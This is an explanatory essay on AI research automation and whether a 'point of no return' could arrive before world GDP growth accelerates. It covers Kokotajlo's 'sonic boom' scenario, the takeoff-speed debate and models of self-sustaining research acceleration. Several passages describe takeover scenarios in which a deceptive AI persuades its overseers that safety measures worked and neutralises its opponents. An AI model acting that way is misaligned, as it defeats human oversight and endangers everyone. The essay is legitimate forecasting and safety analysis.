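# Automated AI research and the risk of a point of no return before GDP growth accelerates

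## The scenario and its terms

AI research automation is the growing use of AI systems to design, build and test new AI systems. Unlike most other uses of AI, it produces better AI, which can take over more of the same work. If this cycle repeats quickly enough, AI could change a great deal before the rest of the economy has absorbed the early versions. Experts disagree about how likely that is. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University. It describes some observers who expect full automation of AI research, with rapidly accelerating capabilities and less human control over the results, and others who see only a mundane extension of existing software tools.

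Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2020, sketched how automated AI research could end in catastrophe while the economic statistics still looked normal. The scenario is one sentence long, and almost every term in it needs explaining.

### Growth and its customary pace

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all final goods and services that a country produces in a year. It excludes whatever firms use up in making other things, so the flour in a loaf of bread is not counted twice. World GDP, which Kokotajlo calls gross world product or GWP, is the sum over all countries. Growth figures are adjusted for inflation. World GDP usually grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years. A growth acceleration is a lasting and measurable rise above that pace. A single year of faster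 growth does not qualify, because a recovery from a recession can also produce one.

The scenario is worded in terms of growth "past 3%/yr", but in a comment under the essay Kokotajlo explained that he meant a noticeably higher rate, "say, to 9%+ per year", which would double the world economy in about eight years. A higher threshold would be reached later, which makes it easier for anything else to happen first. With a threshold of 9%, growth of 6% would not count as an acceleration. Replying to another reader, Kokotajlo also agreed that GDP in the most technologically advanced countries is a better measure than world GDP, because growth will presumably speed up there first. He thought that most of his points held for that measure too.

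### The "sonic boom"

Kokotajlo's essay lists nine ways in which AI could bring about a point of no return before GDP growth accelerates. A point of no return is roughly the time after which people can no longer do much to prevent a catastrophe. The eighth way is the "R&D tool 'sonic boom'", in which research and development tools improve so fast that, by the time a technology has raised growth above 3%, "a series of better and better things" already exists. At least one of these can cause a point of no return, and very little time then remains. Kokotajlo notes that others had used the name in a related but different sense, but does not explain it. It presumably refers to the way an aircraft has already passed overhead when people on the ground hear its sonic boom.

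The sentence contains five assumptions, and the scenario needs all of them.

1. Research tools speed up the making of better research tools. Kokotajlo wrote of R&D tools in general, which would cover laboratory robots and chip-design software. AI that does AI research is the purest case, since tool and product are the same kind of thing.
2. The improvements arrive as a sequence of systems within the time that the economy needs to respond to an early one. The number that fit depends on the development cycle, the time from an improvement in AI to its return as better research in the next system. With a cycle of six months and an economy that takes three years to respond (invented figures, as Kokotajlo gives none), about six further generations would exist before the growth statistics registered the first.
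3. One system in the sequence has a catastrophic capability. One is enough. The sentence leaves open what the capability is, and whether the AI acts on its own or people misuse it.
4. The time to no return, counted from the first existence of that system, is very short.
5. The economy has not yet sped up.

Kokotajlo writes that growth might lag behind either because nobody has yet invented the AI that could raise it, or because such AI exists but has not been used widely enough or for long enough. The sonic boom scenario relies on the second reason. In it, AI that could make the world much richer already exists and eventually does so, but the trouble comes from what researchers build in the meantime.

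Kokotajlo attached no probability to the scenario and opened it with "maybe". He also made only a modest claim for the whole list, calling his arguments inconclusive and saying the point of no return might coincide with faster growth or come years after it. In a later comment on the essay, he wrote that it would probably come before growth accelerated.

Three other entries on the list are easily confused with the sonic boom. One is the sudden jump to general capability, in which all the important skills turn out to be closely related, so AI goes quickly from doing nothing important to doing everything, at first badly and expensively and then well and cheaply. The sonic boom requires only many steps in a short time, rather than a single jump.

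A single AI system that costs a million dollars a day to run might still be worth it as the power behind a political faction, but automating ordinary jobs requires AI that is cheaper than the people who do them. A political or military takeover could therefore come before GDP growth accelerates, even without AI that improves itself.

States might also hoard their technology in a kind of cold war, so that most of the world's best AI research is not for sale. In the sonic boom scenario, the technology may be on sale to everyone, but developers replace it faster than buyers can put it to use. The scenarios can combine, since a government that automated its AI research in secret would be hoarding technology and might also be heading for a sonic boom.

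### The point of no return

Two months before the essay on GDP, Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* defined the point of no return as the day on which the people trying to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He was thinking about career planning. Someone who expects AI to seize political control in fifteen years might start training that becomes useful in twelve, and find that by then nothing they do can change the outcome.

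In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a developer has built an artificial general intelligence, a system that can do the whole range of intellectual work, and it surpasses humans. The developer still keeps it contained, but nobody knows how to align it, meaning how to make it pursue the goals its makers intend. Other developers will soon have their own versions and will release them, because there is too little time to convince them of the danger. Only another unaligned system will be strong enough to oppose an unaligned system. AI conquest may take years, but on Kokotajlo's account the point of no return has already passed while the first system is still contained.

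A reader objected in the comments that no such day objectively exists, because a point of no return depends on which interventions are possible. A one-kilogram ball in free fall, for example, gains about 9.8 kg·m/s of momentum every second. If the only way to stop it is a net that breaks above 19.6 kg·m/s, the last chance passes after two seconds. With a net twice as strong, it passes after four. The question of when the fall became unstoppable therefore has no answer unless we specify which nets are available. The reader thought that influence over AI was lost in a similar but much messier way, with some lost when OpenAI was founded and some already lost in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on alignment.

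Kokotajlo agreed with most of this. He replied that his definition always referred to a "we", some group with a certain amount of influence. He meant the influence the group has now, so earlier losses do not count, and the point of no return comes when the group has lost most of its remaining influence. The essay had mentioned that control might slip away over several years and that the process might already have begun, but only in its closing lines.

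A single date for the point of no return is a simplification. Once someone specifies the group, the measures open to it and the share of its present influence it must lose, the point of no return becomes a period without sharp boundaries. One can then ask whether that period falls before growth accelerates. Sometimes the answer will be clear. But if the group loses influence over ten years and growth accelerates in the fifth, the question has no good answer and is not worth arguing about.

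This difficulty affects the sonic boom less than it would a slow decline, because much of the loss happens in a brief period when the time to no return is very short. But some of the difficulty remains, because a treaty that takes four years to negotiate stops being a remedy four years before the end, when the dangerous system may still be several generations away, while an order to shut down a data centre remains useful for much longer.

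### Why Kokotajlo wrote against economic yardsticks

In the essay, Kokotajlo mainly argues against measuring AI progress by its effect on the economy. He cites the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who thinks of "transformative AI" as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. He also reports a common inference that transformative AI must be at least five years away, because otherwise AI would already be raising growth at least a little. If the point of no return can come before growth rises, the lack of such growth doesn't show that this point is also at least five years away.

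"Takeoff" is the passage of AI from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. Writers had usually described its speed in loose terms such as days or decades, but in a February 2018 blog post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on world output. Takeoff is slow if output completes a doubling within four years before the first one-year doubling begins. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. A four-year doubling takes growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling takes 100%. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because a somewhat worse AI should precede an extremely powerful one and should already have a large effect.

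Past economic growth has mostly been gradual in this sense. For the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo searched estimates of world output, starting well before 10,000 BC, for any doubling that was not preceded by one at most four times as long. He found two apparent cases, one between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, and one between 4,000 and 3,000 BC. Data for such early times are sparse, and both doublings took a thousand years or more, so the search is weak evidence about what software can do in a decade.

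Kokotajlo argued that the test measures the wrong thing, because people need to foresee the point of no return and growth is only "tenuously and noisily connected" to it. The test can also be misleading about the technology itself. The forum post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not. AI may improve gradually for years while the part it drives is too small to matter, and then that part may outweigh the rest.

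Growth without any sudden jump can count as either a slow or a fast takeoff under Christiano's test. Suppose the rest of the economy grows at 3% a year and the AI part starts tiny and multiplies by a constant factor each year. If the factor is three, world output completes a four-year doubling shortly before the first one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff counts as slow. If the factor is four, output rises by only about two thirds in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff counts as fast.

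Kokotajlo wanted to define a slow takeoff by conditions in the period leading up to the first potential point of no return: whether there have been smaller failures to learn from, whether many people are worried, whether several projects and kinds of AI share the lead or one dominates, and whether the world is already visibly strange. He admitted that this definition is much less precise than one based on a doubling time, but thought the trade-off was worth it.

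### Order and warning

The scenario suggests two claims that readers can easily mistake for one. The first is that the point of no return comes before GDP growth accelerates, and the second is that people have little time to react. Warning time is the period between the first recognisable sign of a catastrophic capability, from any source, and the point of no return. The second claim does not follow from the first, because GDP is one of many possible sources of warning, and probably a slow one.

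Kokotajlo's essay describes a case in which the point of no return comes before GDP growth accelerates, but with plenty of warning. New technologies take several years to spread far enough to affect world GDP, and a deceptive AI, once built, needs less time than that to neutralise its opponents. By then, weaker AI has been earning enormous profits for years, research is visibly accelerating, there have been plenty of smaller accidents, and everyone is already alarmed. When growth does accelerate, it jumps from 3% a year to 300%, with no period at 30% in between.

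He pairs it with a case that passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff but gives almost no warning. A government requisitions the country's major computing centres and, together with a leading company, scales up existing designs into a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The system soon neutralises its opposition. Because it is so expensive, and restrictions on it and shortages of computing power slow further progress, world output goes through a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. The point of no return passes near the start of this slow takeoff.

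Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, holds the most extreme form of the order claim. When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the 2018 post, Yudkowsky said he expected world GDP to stay on trend until the world ends abruptly. On this view, growth would never reach 30%, because the world would end first. He accepted that one could always find earlier systems that foreshadowed the last one, but doubted that people would respond to them in time.

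Growth could also accelerate first and still not provide a useful warning. An economic boom driven by familiar kinds of AI would make people generally more alert, but they could not tell from it that one developer's newest model had acquired a dangerous skill nobody had tested for.

In the sonic boom, the time to no return, which starts once the dangerous system exists, is short. Warning can start sooner, if tests on the system's predecessors show that the capability is coming, or later, if nobody recognises what the system can do. A time to no return of three weeks could therefore come with two years of warning or none at all.

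## Why a point of no return could come before faster growth

In 2020, Kokotajlo thought that only AI was likely to speed up the world economy in the following twenty years or so. Space mining, fusion power and 3D printing could do it in principle, but probably not that soon. Robots could too, but they would need better machine vision and motor control, which are advances in AI. Faster growth and a point of no return caused by AI would therefore both be effects of better AI. Kokotajlo compares forecasting AI from GDP to forecasting fossil fuel use from the trend in global temperature.

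### Two effects with separate delays

A point of no return and faster GDP growth would each follow some advance in AI capability after a delay. Their order depends on which capability comes first, by how much, and how long each delay lasts. Kokotajlo writes that "variance and uncertainty are on my side," and he puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects the two events to come together. That person must show that the capabilities are closely related and the delays similar.

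These arguments support only Kokotajlo's view of GDP's value as an indicator. Because the timing of both faster growth and a point of no return is uncertain, the two are unlikely to arrive together, but that uncertainty doesn't tell us which will come first. Kokotajlo accepts this, and labels the essay "Strong opinion, lightly held". To conclude that the point of no return will come first, we need further reasons to think that it will arrive soon and that growth will take a long time to accelerate.

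Kokotajlo argues that the growth delay could be long because much work lies between an invention and its effect on the economy. Firms have to design new products and robots, test them, and build factories and chip plants to make them in quantity. They also have to compete with established firms that have already paid their fixed costs and raised barriers to newcomers. In a later note, he credits Yudkowsky with the idea that regulation might also keep AI from transforming the economy until it is powerful enough to get around the rules. The forum post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* mentions housing and medicine as fields where governments might hold AI back, but expresses doubt that the same forces would keep AI out of safety research. They would probably not keep it out of other AI research either, since a developer needs no planning permission or clinical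 trial to try a new training method on its own computers. Regulation could therefore lengthen the growth delay with little effect on the development cycle.

Kokotajlo argues that the point of no return could come quickly because a hostile AI would at first only have to neutralise the people who would stop it. It could then take its time over any conquest. If the method meant to make the system safe had failed, the system would need to persuade those in charge that the method had worked and that people who want more safeguards worry too much. Many respected people would presumably be saying so anyway. In 2020, Kokotajlo described the opposition as a tiny group of researchers and bloggers. A larger and better-connected opposition would take longer to neutralise, so this part of his argument weakens as concern about AI spreads.

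### The timing condition

In the sonic boom, several generations of AI separate the system that could raise growth from the one that causes the catastrophe. Start a clock when the first AI able to accelerate growth, if widely used, comes into existence. Let $D$ be the growth delay, $R$ the time to no return, and $c_1, c_2, \dots, c_n$ the lengths of the development cycles that lead from that AI to the dangerous one. The point of no return comes before growth accelerates if

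$$c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n + R < D.$$

In an example with invented numbers, the dangerous system is the fifth one developed after the AI that could raise growth. The first of the five takes 6 months to develop and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, so they take 6, 4.8, 3.8, 3.1 and 2.5 months, or about 20 months in total. If the point of no return comes 3 months after the dangerous system, it comes at month 23. If growth takes 36 months to accelerate after the AI that could raise it, it accelerates 13 months after the point of no return.

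Other invented numbers can reverse the order. All times in the table are in months.

| Further systems | First cycle | Later cycles | Building time | Time to no return | Total | Growth delay | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 20% shorter each time | 20 | 3 | 23 | 36 | Point of no return |
| 8 | 6 | 20% shorter each time | 25 | 3 | 28 | 36 | Point of no return |
| 5 | 6 | constant | 30 | 3 | 33 | 36 | Point of no return |
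| 8 | 6 | constant | 48 | 3 | 51 | 36 | Faster growth |
| 5 | 12 | 20% shorter each time | 40 | 3 | 43 | 36 | Faster growth |
| 5 | 6 | 20% shorter each time | 20 | 3 | 23 | 18 | Faster growth |

In the original example, the growth delay has the largest effect on the gap between the two events. A 10% change in that delay moves the gap by 3.6 months, compared with 2 months for a 10% change in the length of every cycle and only nine days for a 10% change in the time to no return. The very short time to no return is the most alarming part of Kokotajlo's sentence, but it hardly affects which event comes first. Doubling it to 6 months would still leave the point of no return 10 months ahead of faster growth.

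When the dangerous system is many generations away, the trend in cycle length is the most important input. Eight six-month cycles take 48 months. If the first cycle takes six months and each later one is 20% shorter than the one before, eight cycles take 25 months and even an endless series takes only 30. The point of no return would then come before faster growth, however many generations it takes. Real cycles can't shrink forever, because experiments and training runs take time. They shrink only if better AI speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down.

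The condition also ignores the growth delays of systems that come after the first useful AI. Each later system starts its own delay, and a better system may spread faster, so the delay that matters is the one that ends first. In the original example, the third further system exists after about 15 months. If businesses could adopt it so quickly that growth rose 6 months later, growth would accelerate in month 21, two months before the point of no return, even though the first system would still have needed 36 months.

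### The case for earlier growth

Christiano accepts that current AI is slow to deploy, but he expects very powerful AI to be fast to deploy, so he expects AI in between to take an intermediate time. On this view, firms could deploy a system and speed up the economy in the months or years before a much better version existed. Kokotajlo later recalled a conversation in which Christiano gave examples of AI products with far shorter development cycles than earlier products. Kokotajlo found the examples helpful but did not change his position much.

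The deployment argument is part of a more general case for gradual change. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) expected a weaker AI to come first, because a slightly worse version of something is easier to work out how to make, and he thought it would raise growth almost as much. He suggested that AI too weak to produce growth of 100% a year might still produce 50%, and that the two stages would probably be years apart. If he is right about the gap, growth will already be far above the usual 3% when the first incredibly powerful AI appears.

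Developers have a financial reason to build the intermediate systems. Christiano reasoned that if a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to spend half as much on a weaker AI that could transform the world, and profit from it in the meantime. This is a good reason to expect the weaker system to exist, but a less good reason to expect growth to accelerate first, because the economy would have to respond within about six months.

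Critics of gradualism often point to human evolution. Chimpanzees have brains built much like ours but almost none of our effect on the world, which suggests that a small improvement in design can make an enormous difference. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers try to make AI useful at every stage. Yudkowsky was unpersuaded. He thought a gradual takeoff would require AI that was general enough to double the world economy in four years but not general enough to improve itself dangerously, and that nobody could build anything better in those four years. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, GDP could still work as a measure if someone found a way to price whatever AI systems made for their own purposes after wiping out humanity. GDP would then accelerate in Yudkowsky's scenario too, but too late for anyone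 to benefit from the warning.

The dispute over chimpanzees is about sudden jumps, but the sonic boom argument doesn't depend on them. Kokotajlo can accept that a weaker system always comes first, that it could raise growth, and that its makers want to sell it. His remaining disagreement with Christiano is about how many better systems developers can build before the weaker one has spread through the economy. If developers build a better system every six months and each system takes a year to raise growth, Christiano is probably right. If the delay is five years, he is right only if one of the later systems spreads much faster.

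### Useful tasks and dangerous tasks

At the end of his essay, Kokotajlo discusses another objection, that AI can be economically useful in many more ways than it can be catastrophic. If skills arrive in no particular order, useful ones should come first, and growth should rise at least somewhat before the first point of no return.

Kokotajlo replies that a few useful skills are not enough to accelerate world growth. AI would have to automate an unusually large share of the tasks that people do, and he suggests 30% for the sake of argument. By then, he says, "it doesn't seem crazy" that AI has also automated enough tasks to make at least one point of no return possible. He is right to distinguish the first useful application from faster world growth, which needs thousands of applications at once. But the 30% figure is a guess, and whether those tasks would include a dangerous set needs checking.

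Growth depends on how fast AI automates work as well as on how much it has already automated. Suppose AI works at no cost, and the people it replaces move immediately into the remaining tasks. Automating a share $x$ of tasks then multiplies output by $1/(1-x)$. To raise growth from 3% to 9%, AI would need to automate about 5.5% of tasks in a year, and three years at that pace would bring the total to 16%. On these generous assumptions, growth could accelerate well before AI had automated 30% of tasks. If AI were costly, or displaced workers struggled to find new jobs, AI would have to automate more tasks to raise growth as much.

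Automation isn't random, because software can already reach work that people do at a computer. Much of what might make an AI dangerous, such as AI research, hacking and persuasion, is work of that kind. Suppose that a catastrophe requires AI to master five particular tasks, and that AI has automated 30% of all tasks. If those were a random 30%, the chance that they include all five would be $0.3^5$, or about 0.2%, and Kokotajlo's reply would look very weak. But if 40% of all tasks are computer work and AI has automated three quarters of them (the same 30% of the total), the chance that it can do five dangerous computer tasks is $0.75^5$, or about 24%. With three such sets of five tasks and no overlap between them, the chance that AI has mastered at least one set is about 56%.

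The smaller automation figure would favour growth coming first. If growth accelerates when AI has automated only 16% of all tasks, or two fifths of the computer work, the chance for a single dangerous set is about 1%. However, the growth calculation counts tasks that firms have handed over to AI, while the danger depends on tasks that AI is able to do. Firms might have automated 16% of tasks when the best AI could already do 30% or more. The reply therefore still describes a possibility, which is all that Kokotajlo claims for it, and that possibility becomes more likely the further firms' use of AI lags behind what AI can do. The reply is wrong if every route to catastrophe includes a physical task that AI learns late.

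### If AI could replace people perfectly

Under Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. The discussion under *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* includes a calculation evidently by Christiano, since its author refers to having written the post that proposed the test. It assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output. If human output is 1 unit and AI output triples every year, the total is 2 units when the two are equal and 4 units a year later. Four years before that one-year doubling began, AI output was only 1/81 of a unit, so AI growth alone nearly doubled the total over those four years. Ordinary growth in human output supplies the rest, so the takeoff counts as slow.

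If human output grows by 3% a year, an AI growth factor between 2 and about 3.2 gives a slow takeoff, and a higher one gives a fast takeoff. At a factor of 2 or less, output never doubles in a single year. The figures below show the growth of total output in the years around the first one-year doubling, on the same assumptions.

| Year | AI output triples each year | AI output quadruples each year |
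|---|---|---|
| Fourth year before the doubling | 5.6% | 3.6% |
| Third year before | 10% | 5.4% |
| Second year before | 23% | 12% |
| Last year before | 52% | 36% |
| Year of the doubling | 100% | 100% |

The two cases fall on opposite sides of the boundary, but the statistics would look much the same in both, with annual growth passing 9% one or two years before it passes 30%. The forecaster who made the calculation raised his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%, but mostly in worlds close to the boundary. He put the chance of a much more abrupt jump below 10%. His higher estimate is therefore only weak support for the idea that GDP will show little change until the end.

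He thought several factors would slow takeoff. One is that AI and people are still complements, meaning that each makes the other more productive. For example, AI may handle short tasks well while people handle long projects. He gave perhaps a 30% chance that this complementarity alone would make takeoff clearly slow. Another is that research also requires computers and large experiments, so doubling the number of researchers doesn't double the results. A reader disagreed about complements, citing Amdahl's law, the rule that the slowest part of a process limits how much the whole can speed up. If people still do a tenth of the steps at human speed, the process can't run more than ten times faster. Teams of people and AI would then add little compared with full automation, and most of the economic gain would come late and suddenly.

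One of his reasons for a faster takeoff is directly relevant to the sonic boom. Nearly all AI systems might work on AI research, while only a small minority of people do. If AI companies put half of their AI labour back into research, progress could speed up noticeably once AI did the work of millions of people, long before it did the work of billions. On the assumptions in the table, with AI output tripling each year and a world workforce of roughly 3.5 billion, growth reaches 9% when AI does the work of about 110 million average workers. If research begins to speed up when AI does the work of 4 million researchers, and those researchers count as average workers, the speed-up begins about three years before growth reaches 9%, which leaves time for several development cycles.

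The gap shrinks if AI research is worth more than average work. According to the same reply, wages in the field are likely to be at least ten times the typical wage, and perhaps a hundred times. At ten times, the 4 million researchers count as 40 million average workers, and the gap falls from three years to about eleven months. At a hundred times, they count as 400 million, and growth passes 9% before research speeds up, if GDP includes the work at that value. The author doubted that AI companies would receive so large a share of GDP before AI transformed the economy.

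He thought the biggest question was how much revenue general AI would earn before that happened. He guessed it was then earning billions of dollars a year, perhaps growing two- to fourfold annually. If revenue reached tens of trillions, a slow takeoff would be very likely. If it stopped at tens or hundreds of billions, the answer would depend on how one valued speculative investment in AI. World output is around a hundred trillion dollars a year, so an AI industry with yearly revenue of a few hundred billion could be among the most profitable in history without changing the growth rate much.

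### Quiet GDP figures and other alarms

An industry of that size would be hard to overlook, whatever happened to GDP. In the first of Kokotajlo's two contrasting scenarios, where slow adoption holds back growth, the profits from weaker AI are among the things that alarm people. Many projects are also competing with varied designs, so people learn from the failures of more than one system. People could have years of warning even if GDP growth stayed normal.

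In his other scenario, the AI costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It is worse than people at recognising and handling objects but better at science and at predicting what people will do, so it is better suited to neutralising opponents than to factory work. Kokotajlo suggests that it might win by convincing the government that certain restrictions are enough to keep it safe. Those restrictions would also slow its effect on the economy, so the GDP figures would look reassuringly smooth throughout.

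GDP gives no useful warning in either scenario. The scenarios differ in what else people could see, and how early. In the worked example with five further systems, the point of no return came after 23 months. If the second of those systems caused an accident as soon as it existed, in month 11, and people understood what it meant, they would have about 12 months of warning. If nobody recognised the danger until the fifth system was finished, they would have 3 months, even though the growth figures would be the same.

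Kokotajlo thinks that the market value of leading AI companies would be a significantly better indicator than GDP, even if GDP is concrete and easy to measure. Investors can raise a company's value as soon as they expect profits, before its products spread. However, their expectations may be wrong, and a share price doesn't show which skills a new model has. A commenter on *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* asks which statistics would have shown computers replacing typists, given that GDP did not. A count of typists would have shown it, and the nearest equivalent for AI research automation is a count of the research tasks that people no longer do themselves.

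## When automated research keeps accelerating

Handing research to AI makes it faster, but the research may not keep accelerating. A developer whose AI doubles its researchers' output could progress at twice the old pace until the remaining ideas became so hard to find that the pace fell again. The sonic boom requires quick development cycles, and if the dangerous system is many generations away, it probably requires cycles that get shorter. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out the conditions for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if outside inputs such as human researchers and training compute stop growing.

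### Ideas get harder to find

We start with research that people do without AI. Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a system to a given level of capability. If a new method reaches the same level with half the computing power, $A$ doubles. Measured crudely by the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

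The economist Charles Jones published a model of innovation in 1995 that fits this case. Write $\dot A$ for the improvement in efficiency per unit of time and $L$ for the number of researchers. A common form of the model is

$$\dot A = L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is usually below 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find.

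An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay fixed. In Jones's formula, the elasticity of new improvements, $\dot A$, with respect to existing efficiency, $A$, is $\varepsilon = 1-\beta$. Progress accelerates if the growth rate $\dot A/A$ rises as $A$ rises. When $A$ rises by 1%, $\dot A$ rises by $\varepsilon$%, so the growth rate changes by about $(\varepsilon - 1)$%. It therefore rises only if $\varepsilon$ is greater than 1. If $\varepsilon$ is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is below 1, the growth rate falls.

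If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, for example, doubling efficiency raises the absolute improvement per year by 41%. But efficiency itself has doubled, so its growth rate falls by 29%. If $\lambda$ is 1, a developer would need 41% more researchers after every doubling to keep the growth rate steady. Cunningham and colleagues report that the elasticity is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Studies of past software progress also put it below 1 when they leave out any help from AI.

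### When AI joins the research

AI capability, $C$, adds another route from old improvements to new ones. Better algorithms produce more capable AI from the same training compute, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of the elasticities along it, so the condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes

$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

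The first subscript stands for the output and the second for the input. The left-hand side is the total elasticity of new improvements with respect to existing efficiency, and it has to exceed 1 for the same reason as before.

Suppose the direct elasticity is 0.5, a 1% rise in efficiency raises capability by 0.8%, and a 1% rise in capability raises the flow of improvements by 0.5%. The AI loop then adds 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, for a total of 0.9, so progress slows unless outside inputs grow. If AI becomes better at research and a 1% rise in capability raises the flow of improvements by 0.7% instead, the loop adds 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The total is then 1.06, and progress accelerates even if outside inputs don't grow.

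No particular degree of automation guarantees that research keeps accelerating. In this model, even a fully automated laboratory slows down if ideas get harder to find faster than its AI improves, and a laboratory that still employs people can pass the threshold if its AI helps them enough. The mathematician I. J. Good, by contrast, wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

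### A first calibration

Nobody can observe all these elasticities directly, so Cunningham and colleagues regroup them. They combine human researchers, AI workers and experimental compute (computing power for trying out ideas) into one quantity called research effort, $R$, and assume that AI capability speeds up discovery only by raising $R$. Subtracting the direct elasticity from both sides and dividing by what is left on the right gives

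$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\dot A,R}}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

When efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, the return to research equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have staff and computing power at the leading developers, which makes the return about 1.

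The last factor is how much capability rises when algorithms become more efficient. The estimate comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Models trained with ten times the compute score about 15 points higher. If capability is the exponential of the score, its elasticity with respect to training compute is about 6.5. If a gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the score as much as an equal gain in compute, tripling efficiency adds about 7 points.

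The middle factor, the rise in research effort per point on the index, must exceed $1/6.5$, or about 15% in continuously compounded terms. A year of algorithmic progress triples efficiency and adds 7 points. With a return of 1, those 7 points must triple research effort to keep up the pace without more people or chips. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

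The estimate for recent years is about 9% per point, which would less than double research effort over 7 points. It is based on the 16-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not established that AI helped engineers at all. Staff at Anthropic later reported a fourfold gain in productivity. To reach the threshold, the gain over those 16 points would have to be almost twelvefold. Cunningham and colleagues think that fourfold is very likely an overestimate. But they also think the effect per point is rising, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

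The evidence for these inputs is weak, and modest changes to them reverse the conclusion. Published estimates of annual efficiency growth range from 1.5-fold for small training runs to tenfold for all algorithmic progress combined. With tenfold growth in efficiency and the same assumed growth in effort as before, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, so an effect of 9% is enough to pass it. But if the true productivity gain was twofold, the effect is only 4% per point, which is below even this lower threshold. Research effort may also have grown faster than the calibration assumes, which would mean a lower return for the same progress. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

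Spending data offer another way to estimate the middle factor. Older data suggest that one point on the index is worth about as much as running 15–30% more AI workers. If developers spend their money efficiently, research effort rises by that percentage multiplied by the share of the research budget that goes to running AI. A 15% effect would require developers to spend between half and all of their research budgets on running AI. They don't publish the share, but it's probably still much lower, which is a reason to doubt even the 9%.

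The figure of 6.5 also depends on algorithmic gains working at any scale, but there is evidence that many of them help mainly in larger training runs. If developers stopped adding training compute, better algorithms might do little to improve capability. In a note for METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, two of the nine economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

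An AI loop below the threshold can still matter a good deal. On the figures above, its strength is $1 \times 0.087 \times 6.5$, or 0.56. If developers permanently raise research effort by 1% through hiring or buying chips, efficiency eventually rises by 1%. The better AI then adds another 0.56% to research effort, the resulting progress adds 0.31%, and so on, until the total gain is about 2.3%. So AI could more than double the long-run effect of every outside input, and those inputs are growing fast. Kokotajlo's scenario could therefore happen without self-sustaining acceleration. In the earlier table, the point of no return still came before GDP growth accelerated when five further systems took a constant six months each.

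Automated research can also pass the threshold for acceleration and later fall back below it. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that process's compute use to zero, overall efficiency can only double, and the acceleration stops until AI starts to improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts". They also note that progress might accelerate only in the narrow skills that improve algorithms, and that there is a separate feedback loop through the economy, in which higher AI revenue pays for more computing power.

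### Crossing the threshold without noticing

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) derives a closely related threshold by following a single gain through successive development cycles. The measure works like the reproduction number of an epidemic, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. Gains multiply if one improvement in AI research ability leads to more than one equally large improvement in the next cycle, and die out if it leads to less than one.

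The number is

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}.$$

Here $a$ is the boost that a step forward in AI could give to later research, $\chi$ is the fraction of that boost that survives until the next system is in use, and $\sigma$ is how much harder that step makes further progress. Suppose a step could raise research productivity by 30%, two thirds of the boost survives, and further progress becomes 10% harder. Then $\mathcal{R}$ is $0.2/0.1$, or 2.

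The reproduction number determines whether extra gains grow, but not how fast. Let $d$ be the rate at which increasing difficulty alone would reduce research productivity, and $\tau$ the length of a development cycle in years. An extra gain grows at the rate $m$ that solves

$$m + d = d\,\mathcal{R}\,e^{-m\tau}.$$

In an example with invented figures, a cycle takes six months and $d$ is 20% a year. If $\mathcal{R}$ has just risen to 1.1, the system is past the threshold, but an extra gain takes almost 40 years to double, which is too slow for anyone to see in a benchmark chart. When $\mathcal{R}$ is 2, the doubling time is about four years.

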